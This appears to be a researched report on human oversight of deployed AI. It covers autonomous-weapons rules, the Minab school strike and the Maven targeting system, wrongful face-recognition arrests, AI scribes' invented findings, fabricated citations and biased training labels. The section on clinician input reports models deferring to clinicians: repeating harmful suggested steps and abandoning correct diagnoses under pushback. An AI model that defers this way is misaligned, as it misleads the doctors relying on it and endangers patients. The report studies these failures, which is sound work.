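- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles in the same way
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

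The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver does not cover the rule on human judgement.

Critics object most to the word "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up ambiguities in the 2012 text. The US government has long argued that the right level of judgement depends on the weapon and the situation, and CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, notes that the phrase has been central to the US position at the United Nations. A fixed rule would be awkward because a ship's crew has less time to assess an incoming missile than to decide whether to strike a building. But without a definition of "appropriate", a reviewer cannot easily find that a weapon breaches the standard.

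The directive also binds only the Defense Department, so it does not cover the CIA, police or border agencies, as Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic points out. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means and argues for updating the definitions instead of replacing them.

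Software that recommends targets but doesn't fire is one reason to update them. Under the directive, a weapon is still semi-autonomous if software finds targets and suggests them to the operator, as long as the operator keeps control over the selection. An operator who accepts a hundred suggestions without examining any has still formally selected the targets, and the weapon doesn't need senior review.

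### New US measures in 2026

*Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reports that in June 2026 President Trump directed the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster. In the same week, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill with rules on military AI. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, but also specifies in more detail what "appropriate levels of human judgment" means.

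Under the committee's text, operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene or end its operation, and take manual control through a fail-safe. The system must give them adequate monitoring data and keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The bill would write the directive's review process into law, create a repository of failures and near misses, and prohibit the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Unlike a separate bill, it would not prohibit AI in nuclear targeting.

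The records and the repository would add most to the present rules, because investigators could use them to compare what the system proposed with what the operator did. Testing may be a weak point, because the bill gives much of it to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the administration had proposed to cut by two-thirds. The committee's rules become binding only if both houses of Congress pass them and the president signs the bill.

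The Pentagon is reorganising its forces around autonomous weapons. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a memo of 30 November sets October 2027 as the date for initial operations. Congress must authorise a new command of this type, but the memo adds that Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. The deadlines Vincent lists concern careers in robotics, purchasing powers and the choice of a commander, and none concerns human control of the weapons.

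### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so one state can block an agreement. A group of government experts has drafted elements of a possible instrument, which would require "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The group's mandate ran until a review conference in November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a binding treaty by 2026.

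More than 120 states support a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. France and Germany favour banning weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and regulating the rest. The United States and Russia consider existing law sufficient, and India has called a treaty premature. China supports a ban, but its narrow definition would cover only lethal systems that learn by themselves and that nobody can stop once they start, which few militaries would want.

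In November 2025 a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 156 to 5 for a resolution urging the experts to finish their work with a view to negotiations. The United States and Russia voted against it. General Assembly votes don't require consensus, so supporters could negotiate a treaty there without the main military powers. Such a treaty might influence other states, as the 1997 ban on landmines did, but it would not bind the countries developing the most advanced systems.

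### How people check a target

Most human checking of a fixed target, such as a base, takes place long before a weapon is activated, although most of the argument over autonomous weapons concerns what happens afterwards. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) draws on former military officials to describe the US process up to the strike. *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen, CNN) describes the damage assessment that follows.

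| Step | Who checks | What they check | When, or how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the target list | Intelligence analysts | Whether the site is military, using satellite images and other intelligence | Over years or decades |
| Legal scrutiny | Military lawyers | Whether the list contains protected sites, such as schools | While the site is on the list |
| Planning the strike | Planners using the Maven Smart System | Priorities, munitions and fuel | Minutes, for work that once took hours or days |
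| Final review | Human reviewers | Whether the target is still legitimate | In the last 24 to 48 hours |
| Damage assessment | Analysts | What the strike hit, and later why | From the first days after the strike |

Maven, built by the company Palantir, can suggest and rank targets, but a commander authorises the strike. The system combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence, and uses language models such as Anthropic's Claude to summarise documents.

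The final review had a weakness because reviewers commonly asked for a computer-vision comparison of old and new satellite images only if they noticed something odd. A reviewer who saw only an outdated description of the site had little reason to ask for one.

The 24 to 48 hours are also for the whole list of targets, not for each one. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. Over two 12-hour days, ten reviewers could spend about 14 minutes on each of 1,000 targets, and a single reviewer could spend less than a minute and a half on each.

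Humans have even less time to review moving targets and individual people. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported, citing unnamed intelligence officers, that some officers in Gaza spent about 20 seconds on each person whom an AI system called Lavender had marked as a militant, mainly to confirm that the target was male. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that analysts examine each target independently. If the officers' account is right, a human was involved in each decision but had too little time to assess the evidence.

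### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) reports that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died.

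The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. Within a week, the US military's first assessments pointed to its own forces, and Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, later testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. The government has not formally accepted responsibility. President Trump first blamed Iran, then said it was possible that old intelligence or a US mistake had played a part. The Pentagon had still not published its full report in October, when Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported a plan to withhold it until after the midterm elections.

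According to several accounts, the target record was wrong. US databases listed the compound as a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, which still used other buildings nearby. By 2017 new walls and entrances had separated the school from the base, and a 2018 satellite image showed a football pitch and playground markings. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps. Bloomberg reported in June that an analyst had noticed changes as early as 2019, but had recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

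It is less certain why nobody caught the error before the strike, because the explanations come mostly from unnamed officials. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that human error was more likely to be the cause than new technology. Unnamed officials told Bloomberg for a September investigation that some staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or contradictory records. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence, and that no evidence showed its software was at fault.

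According to Cohen, CNN's sources instead said senior commanders had bypassed warnings about severely outdated intelligence for the sake of "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that the warnings appeared in the Pentagon's own platform for developing targets.

The two accounts imply different failures. Staff who assumed that the software would warn them, and took the lack of a warning as reassurance, made an error of omission through automation bias. Commanders who saw a warning and went ahead put speed before checking, rather than trusting the machine too much. Both could have happened, since different people may have used different systems. A better warning would address the first failure, but the second requires a rule that forbids a strike until someone has renewed the intelligence.

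The Pentagon had also cut the staff who might have checked the site again. Its teams for reducing civilian harm had shrunk by about 90% in recent years, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. No one on these teams reviewed the Minab site before the launch. Current and former officials told Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, that the programme the administration ended in 2025 would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the past year. They meant military operations in general, and a larger team might still have failed to identify this school.

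Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concluded that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war require. In September, a UN fact-finding mission went further and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, and that the failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence". "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires.

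Oversight after the strike was slow too. The third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence, had not begun by early July. Cohen's sources said that Central Command had restricted access to interviews that might have helped commanders who were still ordering strikes. A US official said that an independent investigation had replaced the third stage. This may explain why the assessment had not begun, but people planning new strikes needed the lessons well before a final report.

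Central Command has since changed its procedures. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports dozens of changes to Maven, which can now flag inconsistent intelligence and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Staff also use more public information and follow stricter rules for refreshing planned targets. Maven still cannot correct the official databases, so a person has to act on its flags.

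### How much speed is worth

Some defensive weapons have to act faster than people can. A missile may reach a ship within seconds of appearing on radar, and a large drone attack may involve more targets than a crew can approve one at a time. Jamming strengthens the case for autonomy, because a drone that loses contact with its operator must finish the attack by itself or fail. A country that requires a human decision for every use of force could lose to an opponent that doesn't.

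People also make mistakes that software might prevent. Albergotti argues that Minab was a human error that AI would probably have avoided, since a web search could have revealed the school. The Decoder describes a similar proposal for software to compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for human review. The Pentagon's changes to Maven likewise use AI to give human reviewers better grounds for doubt, which does not require an autonomous weapon.

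Supporters of tighter control answer that speed reduces the value of human approval. At a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026, witnesses warned that approval may not be enough to keep control, because AI increasingly identifies and recommends targets, which leaves less time to intervene. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the concern extended beyond weapons that select and engage targets themselves. Jack Shanahan, the founding director of the Pentagon's Project Maven, has also warned of "short-circuiting critical human review".

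Accuracy is another concern. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. Those figures are too old to describe the current system, but camouflage remains a problem. A Ukrainian drone developer told Air Force Times that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets because of it. Defensive systems have also killed friendly forces. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Patriot system misclassified a British and an American aircraft as threats, and Patriot batteries shot them down, killing three people.

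The argument from speed is strongest for missile defence and weakest for fixed targets. The compound in Minab had been on file for years, and planners could have checked it at any time before the war. Commanders may have good reason to hit many targets at once, before an enemy can move its forces or shoot back, but the list can still be verified beforehand. Spending an hour checking each of 1,000 targets would take about 42 analysts two 12-hour days, which is little work for a military that can fire 1,000 precision weapons in a day.

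### Face matches and wrongful arrests

In a typical face-recognition search, police submit a picture from a security camera and the software returns the most similar faces in a database. It may do so even if the offender isn't in the database, so the top result can be an innocent person who looks like the offender. Many US police departments therefore treat a match as a lead that needs other evidence. Maryland law has required this since October 2024, but no federal law does. The EU AI Act will require two people to verify such a match separately, subject to the police exception described earlier.

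Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit shows how a confirmation can fail. In 2018 someone stole watches from a shop, and a search using a blurry image from the shop's camera returned Williams's old driving licence photo. Detectives put the photo in a line-up and showed the line-up to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video. She picked Williams. Police arrested him in January 2020 in front of his family and held him for about 30 hours.

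The line-up did not independently check the software's match. The software had chosen Williams because he resembled the man in the video, and the contractor then chose the photo that most resembled the same man. Independent evidence would have to be about something other than his face, such as his location that day. Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based on a face match alone, or on a line-up that directly follows one, without other evidence. The city also paid Williams $300,000 and agreed to audit its earlier cases.

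Such a rule works only if detectives look for other evidence. New York's police already treated matches as leads when they arrested Trevis Williams (no relation to Robert) in April 2025. A witness had picked him from a line-up after a face search. He was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described, and his phone records placed him about 12 miles away. Police held him for more than two days, and prosecutors dropped the case in July. Detectives could have compared his height with her description before arresting him.

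The Washington Post reported in January 2025 that 15 US police departments had arrested people after a face match without independent evidence, in most cases against their own policies. These cases do not show how often matches are wrong, because departments rarely publish how many searches they run or how many lead to the right person. Police can also point to serious crimes that a match helped them solve, and requiring further evidence before an arrest would preserve most of that benefit.

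Live face recognition leaves officers less time to check a match. London's police use cameras that compare passers-by with a watchlist, and after an alert an officer decides whether to stop the person. In February 2024 officers stopped Shaun Thompson, a community worker, near London Bridge after a false match. They questioned him for more than 20 minutes and asked for his fingerprints, although he had shown them identification. An officer in the street can compare the person's face with the watchlist photo, but also needs clear instructions on what evidence is enough to let the person go.

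### Risk flags at the border

Border agencies use software to select travellers for further checks. EU rules on airline passenger data, adopted in 2016, require staff to review every automated match individually before passing it to the authorities that may act on it. In a 2022 judgment, the EU's Court of Justice noted that these reviews had found that at least five of every six people flagged in 2018 and 2019 were matched wrongly. The reviewers were therefore doing more than approving the software's results, but the figure does not measure how many dangerous travellers the software missed.

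The court also prohibited self-learning systems that change their own screening criteria without human involvement. It reasoned that staff might not be able to tell why such a system had flagged someone, and so could not review the match properly. It did not object to automated screening as long as people set the criteria.

The EU planned to launch a travel authorisation system in late 2026 for visitors who don't need a visa. Software compares each application with police and migration databases, a watchlist and a set of risk indicators, and approves it automatically if nothing matches. If there is a match, a central unit has up to 12 hours to check whether the data concern the applicant. A national unit then assesses the case and normally has to decide within 96 hours of the application. It may never refuse an application automatically because the applicant fits a risk indicator.

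A tool's rating can influence the outcome even when an official makes every decision. Until August 2020, the UK Home Office used a tool that rated visa applications green, amber or red, partly on the basis of nationality. Officials gave red applications more scrutiny and were more likely to refuse them. Those refusals could then make a nationality look riskier and lead to more red ratings. Only systemic oversight, in this case comparing ratings and refusals across nationalities, could reveal this loop. The Home Office withdrew the tool after campaigners challenged it in court.

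US immigration officers have used a phone app called Mobile Fortify since 2025 to identify people in the street by their faces. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said officials had told Congress that they treat a match as "definitive" and that an officer may disregard a birth certificate showing US citizenship. If his account is accurate, officers can treat a match as proof of identity rather than a lead to check, and a misidentified citizen may be unable to correct the mistake by showing a birth certificate.

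## How does false information get into deployed systems and their records?

To check an AI system's output, a reviewer needs reliable information to compare it with. At Minab, the target database itself was wrong. AI systems also create false information and pass on what they receive. It gets into them and their records by four main routes:

- The model invents something, or leaves out something important.
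- The training data, or documents that the system retrieves, contain falsehoods.
- A user supplies a falsehood, and the model builds on it.
- Someone files an unchecked output as a record, which people and other systems later trust.

One error can take several of these routes. If an AI scribe puts an invented diagnosis in a visit note and the doctor signs the note, another AI tool that reads the patient's record a year later may treat the diagnosis as fact.

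### Inventions and omissions in clinical notes

A language model writes text piece by piece, each time choosing a likely continuation. Doctors' notes usually list examination findings, so a model may add one that nobody mentioned. When Ontario tested 20 AI scribes, one draft included "no masses found" although the recording never mentioned masses, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. Omissions happen because the model has to reduce a long conversation to a short note and can pick the wrong details to keep. In an outpatient trial described in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a doctor said the tool had "emphasised the more minor problems".

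In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) measured such errors in clinics at the University of California, Davis. In July and August 2024, 31 doctors used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of the drafts. They found omissions in 18% of those drafts and hallucinations in 11.5%. In 9.3%, the tool had wrongly included or misattributed something people really said, such as listing a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's.

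About two-thirds of the sampled drafts had no errors, but 5.3% had at least one that the doctor rated a serious risk to the patient if left uncorrected, such as an instruction to start taking aspirin that was not part of the plan. If the sample was typical, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts had an error this serious.

The doctor who saw the patient was also responsible for catching errors in the draft, and typically compared it with memory about four hours after the visit. Doctors could not count missing remarks they had forgotten, so the true rate of omissions may be higher. They had also volunteered for the pilot, and most assessed fewer notes than the researchers had asked for.

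Doctors changed nothing in 14.9% of the 960 notes for which editing data were available. This was not necessarily careless, since most drafts were fine. But Taylor and colleagues did not report whether any of the unedited notes contained serious errors, so the study does not show how many of these errors reached patients' records.

### Errors per sentence, per note and per system

Published error rates for AI-written notes range from under 1% to 85%, largely because researchers count different things. Asgari and colleagues, cited in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, had clinicians check 12,999 sentences. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* counted single items, such as a drug's name or strength, in simulated medication histories. Grolleau and colleagues, cited in *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report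 Writing?*, had doctors review 100 whole summaries written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| What the percentage counts | Invented or wrong | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences (Asgari) | 1.47% | 3.45% |
| Items in simulated medication histories | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| Notes from real visits (Davis) | 11.5% contained a hallucination | 18% had an omission |
| Clinical summaries (Grolleau) | 2% contained a hallucination | 25% had an omission |
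| Scribe systems (Ontario) | 45% invented something | 85% missed a key mental-health detail at least once |

Even a low rate of hallucinations per sentence can affect many notes. If 1.47% of sentences are hallucinations and they occur at random, a note of 20 sentences has a 26% chance of containing at least one. Asgari and colleagues judged 44% of the hallucinations significant enough to affect diagnosis or treatment, so about 12% of such notes would contain a significant one. A supplier could truthfully advertise that more than 98% of its sentences are free of hallucinations when about a quarter of its notes contain one. These shares of notes would be lower if the hallucinations clustered in a few notes.

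The Ontario figures describe products, so the fact that nine of the 20 systems invented something during testing does not mean that 45% of their notes contain inventions. Similarly, 47% of surveyed staff in the outpatient trial reported hallucinations, but a person who reported them may have seen a single case in dozens of notes.

These figures also go out of date quickly. C.D. Howe Institute (2026) notes that the Ontario results apply to tools in use up to summer 2025, and the Davis figures are a year older. Grolleau found a low rate of hallucinations, though omissions were still common. The low rate may reflect a better model, but summarising a record is also a different task from listening to a consultation.

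### Invented references

A model asked for a source can produce a plausible author, title and publisher for a book that does not exist. In February 2025 the Norwegian municipality of Tromsø published a research summary to support a plan for fewer and larger schools and nurseries. PwC's *Evaluering av bruk av kunstig intelligens i Tromsø kommune* (2025), which the municipality later commissioned, found that staff had written a text about school size, asked ChatGPT to summarise it, and then asked for sources. Seven of the sources were invented. Because staff had written the text first, they could add citations without reading the sources.

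Each author was responsible for checking their own work. Someone added a comment to the working document asking whether AI had generated the sources, but nobody followed it up. Managers received the documents on the Friday before a Monday presentation and did not check them closely enough to catch a false reference. The project's risk assessment listed 21 risks but not AI. In March, university staff writing a response to the public consultation looked up the references and found the problem. The municipality then stopped the consultation and withdrew the plan.

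PwC concluded that the invented sources had not affected the proposal, because the council had already decided in 2021 that it wanted fewer and larger schools. That is plausible, but it doesn't make the error harmless, because the municipality was asking residents to comment on the plan and had given them invented research on how a school's size affects its quality.

Australia's employment department had a similar problem with a report it commissioned from the consultancy Deloitte in December 2024. The report, dated July 2025, reviewed the system behind the department's rules for penalising jobseekers. It cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford that do not exist and, according to Fortune (2025), contained a fabricated quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte later corrected the report's summary of the Amato case, the test case that ended Robodebt's reliance on averaged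 income.

According to letters released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, Deloitte had used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarise the court case. The department had agreed to AI for analysing computer code, but Deloitte had not told it about the other uses, contrary to the firm's own policy. Officials therefore received what looked like ordinary footnotes. A welfare academic noticed the errors, and a journalist raised them with the department in August.

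After a review directed by its own chief risk officer, Deloitte issued corrected versions in September and said its findings were unaffected. CFO Dive reports that the firm refunded more than A$97,000 of a contract originally worth about A$440,000.

### Falsehoods in the source material

AI models invent some false references and copy others from existing texts. In August 2025 the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador published a 418-page education plan with at least 15 false citations. Price (2025), in *Canada*, reports that one was to a nonexistent 2008 film called *Schoolyard Games*. DigiconAsia (2025) reports that some of the citations came from style guides, which state that their examples are fictitious. A model can pick up such an example in training or from a web search and repeat it without the warning.

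The evidence for this route is weaker than for invention, because nobody has published an account of how the false citations entered the plan. Journalists at Radio-Canada exposed them. The two professors who had led the work for 18 months said they could only assume the errors had happened within government. The minister at the time said the recommendations were unaffected. The Independent's *PCs suggest A.I. errors in Education Accord originated within government* reports that the province, under a new government, hired an outside firm to check every reference.

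A made-up reference copied from a style guide can mislead even a reviewer who looks it up. The title appears in a web search, so the work seems to exist, and the reviewer has to open the page to see that the reference is an example.

### Which errors show in the output

Readers can spot some errors without checking a source. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes an AI scribe that turned the drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg", Dutch for plant care. After a patient described their history of cancer to a cardiologist, the same tool wrote in the note that the patient should continue chemotherapy. A cardiologist would notice that the advice was out of place, but someone in another department might not.

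| Error | Example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Garbled word | "Plant care" instead of a drug | Reading the note |
| Advice outside the doctor's field | "Continue chemotherapy" in a heart clinic | Reading the note and knowing what the clinic does |
| Plausible wrong detail | A 145 mg tablet recorded as 160 mg | The packet, the recording or the patient's record |
| Omission | No mention of a CT scan the doctor had discussed | The recording or the doctor's memory |
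| Invented reference | A book that Crawford never wrote | A library catalogue or the author |
| Real work that does not support the claim | An article cited for a point it does not make | Reading the article |

Better models will probably make fewer garbled errors, leaving reviewers with mistakes that look correct. Careful reading alone is not enough to find these. In *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, the doctor who graded the notes listened to the recordings and consulted transcripts. A busy clinic cannot do that for every visit, though linking each statement to its source could make checking faster.

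### A clinician's mistake, returned as advice

A doctor who asks an AI system for a second opinion can influence the answer by mentioning their own. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested this on 61 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, for which the final diagnosis was known. They used 21 versions of eight models, some of which differed only in how much reasoning the model did before answering. Each version answered each case 20 times under each of three conditions:

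- **Case alone:** the model received only the description of the patient.
- **Expert input:** it also received a list of possible diagnoses that included the correct one, and appropriate next steps.
- **Misleading input:** the list lacked the correct diagnosis, and the next steps were ones that an inexperienced doctor might suggest, most of them potentially harmful.

The models had instructions to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician, but expert input still raised the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points, and all 21 versions improved. Misleading input lowered the share by an average of 5.4 points, with a statistically significant fall in 14 versions. The share fell by 29.8 points for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, but hardly fell for Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

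These averages do not show that good input helps more than bad input harms. The expert list contained the answer, so a model could improve just by copying it. The misleading list left the answer out but did not favor any particular wrong diagnosis.

Models also repeated dangerous suggestions. Clinicians rated how much harm each misleading next step could do. On average, models repeated 58% of the mildly harmful steps and 32% of the potentially fatal ones in at least one of the 20 runs. They repeated only 5% of the potentially fatal steps in more than half the runs. Models might have proposed some of these steps anyway, but comparison with their answers to the case alone showed that the suggestions had a large effect on GPT-4o and almost none on Gemini 3 Pro.

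In another test, a simulated clinician argued with models about their diagnoses. GPT-4o switched in 97% of runs when it was right and the clinician argued for a plausible wrong diagnosis, and in 100% when it was wrong and the clinician was right. Its agreement was therefore almost no evidence that the clinician was correct. Versions of GPT-5 that reasoned before answering gave up a correct diagnosis in only 6–7% of runs, but they accepted a valid correction only about a quarter of the time.

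The reviewer and the system are therefore not independent checks. Suppose a doctor and a model each miss 10% of diagnoses. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss the same diagnosis in 1% of cases. If the model always repeated the doctor's mistakes, both would miss it in 10% of cases, and the doctor would be more confident in each mistake. The doctor sees what looks like a separate analysis but doesn't know what the model would have answered if asked first. Lopez and colleagues could detect the influence because they had that answer and the final diagnosis.

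Adding a statement that the clinician was not confident in their reasoning restored the lost accuracy in the three models tested this way, without removing the benefit of expert input. But clinicians who don't realise they are wrong may need this safeguard most. The study used simulated exchanges with models that newer ones have since overtaken, and it did not test whether doctors would act on the advice. Trials in which physicians receive deliberately wrong diagnoses have tested this.

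False information can also come from an interpreter's mistakes. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated visits in which an interpreter made 20 errors. One scribe repeated 11 of them in its notes, including eight of the ten errors in translating the patient's words. The other repeated 12, including all ten of those. A doctor who does not speak the patient's language could not catch these ten from memory, because the doctor would have heard the same wrong translation.

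### From Copilot to a police report

On 6 November 2025 the English football club Aston Villa played Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham without the Israeli club's fans. West Midlands Police had raised safety concerns in a report to the city council's safety advisory group. According to Ynet's *British police chief admits*, the report cited an earlier match between Maccabi and another English club, West Ham. PC Gamer quotes the entry, which dated the match 9 November 2023. Maccabi and West Ham have never played each other, and West Ham played the Greek team Olympiakos that day.

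The false entry came from Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose AI assistant. The police should have checked it before submitting the report, and a fixture list would have been enough. The advisory group could have made the same check, but it had little reason to verify a football result in a police intelligence report. The public learned of the false entry only after the game.

Chief Constable Craig Guildford then wrongly told MPs that the force did not use AI and that the mistake came from "one individual doing one Google search", according to a Guardian article reproduced by the AI Incident Database. In January 2026 he corrected this and apologised, saying he had believed what he was told. Gizmodo reports that Microsoft could not reproduce the error, so it remains unclear whether Copilot invented the match or misread something it had retrieved.

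The evidence does not establish that the false information caused the ban, although OECD's *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026) presents it as the cause. heise online's *England* notes that the public explanation at the time was the risk of protests, and the advisory group might have banned the fans even without the false entry. The police force suspended its use of Copilot after the error. If the police report had named Copilot as the source of the entry, the advisory group would have known which line to check, and the chief constable would have known what to tell MPs.

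## How does biased training data show up in deployed systems?

Bias may not show in any single answer, unlike an invented reference, which a reader can look up. Bias can enter the data in several ways, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

### A label that stands in badly for what matters

A prediction model learns from past cases, each labeled with the outcome the model should predict. If developers can't measure the outcome they care about, they choose a substitute they can measure. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* defines label bias as the bias that results when the substitute is less accurate for one group.

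The best-known case is an algorithm that US hospitals used to select patients for a programme of extra help from dedicated nurses and other staff. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital (*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, 2019). The programme was meant for the patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost the following year.

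As a simplified example, suppose hospitals spend $2,000 a year on each chronic illness of a White patient but only $1,600 on each illness of a Black patient, who has more trouble getting care. The programme has three places for four patients.

| Patient | Chronic illnesses | Predicted cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (White) | 5 | $10,000 | Admitted |
| B (Black) | 5 | $8,000 | Admitted |
| C (White) | 4 | $8,000 | Admitted |
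| D (Black) | 4 | $6,400 | Left out |

Every cost prediction is correct. But B gets the same score as C despite being sicker, and D is left out despite being as sick as C.

The real data had the same pattern. Among patients whose scores just qualified them for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. At a given score, the two groups' costs hardly differed. In the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

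Removing race from the inputs would not have helped, because the algorithm already excluded it. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a standard accuracy check would also have missed the problem, because it would have accepted cost as a reliable measure and cleared the model.

The developer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients, which partly answers the objection that the finding came from a single medical centre. In an experiment, the researchers and the developer changed the label to a mix of health and cost, and the excess illness among Black patients at the same score fell by 84%. The 2019 paper described a wider rollout only as a goal. Biased labels have become easier to find. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that identified cost as the more biased label from a sample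 of 1,024 patients, balanced by race.

### Groups missing from the data

A model can also be trained on the right label but too few examples of some groups. *Toward equitable digital health* gives the example of a model trained mainly on patients at large city hospitals, which may work poorly in rural clinics. Training usually reduces the total number of errors, so it favours the majority. With 9,500 examples from one group and 500 from another, cutting the larger group's error rate by one percentage point removes 95 errors, while cutting the smaller group's by ten points removes only 50.

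Face recognition is a likely example. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the software that British police use to search their national database. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), police search some 19 million custody photos about 25,000 times a month. The laboratory used photos of 401 volunteers and a test database of about 180,000 custody photos, with equal numbers from each of the six groups in the table below.

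When the volunteer was in the database, the software's top result was correct in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The differences between groups appeared when the volunteer was not in the database, so the software should have returned nobody. The table gives the share of these searches that wrongly returned someone. The threshold is the similarity score a photo must reach to count as a match.

| Person searched for | Threshold 0.85 | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.75 |
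|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% |
| Asian women | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% |
| Asian men | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% |

The risk falls on the person whose old custody photo the software returns, who is usually from the same group as the person police are looking for. At a threshold of 0.9, the software made no false matches but found fewer of the people who were in the database: 98% of Asian, 91% of White and 87% of Black volunteers. The Home Office says that at the setting police use, the software finds over 99% of people who are in the database. In the laboratory's results, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, where the gaps in false matches between groups are large.

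The laboratory did not examine the training data, so its test does not show why the software made more errors for some groups. There is some evidence that missing data is a cause. In 2019 the US standards agency, NIST, found that many algorithms produced more false matches for Asian faces than for White ones, but that some algorithms developed in Asia did not. The gaps persist in the agency's latest tests, according to *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026).

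Police could have reduced the false matches by using a stricter setting. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports that forces successfully argued against a more accurate version because it produced fewer potential suspects. The Home Office has bought a replacement that can run at settings with no significant difference between groups, and planned to test it in operation in early 2026. But in November 2026 police inspectors still found that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

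The Home Office says a trained operator and an investigating officer check every match. The laboratory's test did not cover these checks, and the inspectors found that some investigators did not know officers need further evidence before acting on a match.

### Past decisions learned as if they were correct

Many models learn from what officials or managers decided in the past. If those decisions were unfair, the model will learn to reproduce the unfairness. This can happen even when every recorded decision was accurate. Suppose 5% of benefit claims in each of two groups contain an error, and officials check 40% of the first group's claims but only 10% of the second's. They will record errors in 2% of the first group's claims and 0.5% of the second's. A model trained on those records will rate the first group as four times as risky, and if the agency follows its scores, officials will check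 that group even more.

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax administration began using a self-learning system in 2013 to score benefit applications for the risk of error or fraud. It learned from earlier applications that officials had classed as correct or incorrect, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Applications with the highest scores went to an official for checking. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* found that the official got no information on why a score was high.

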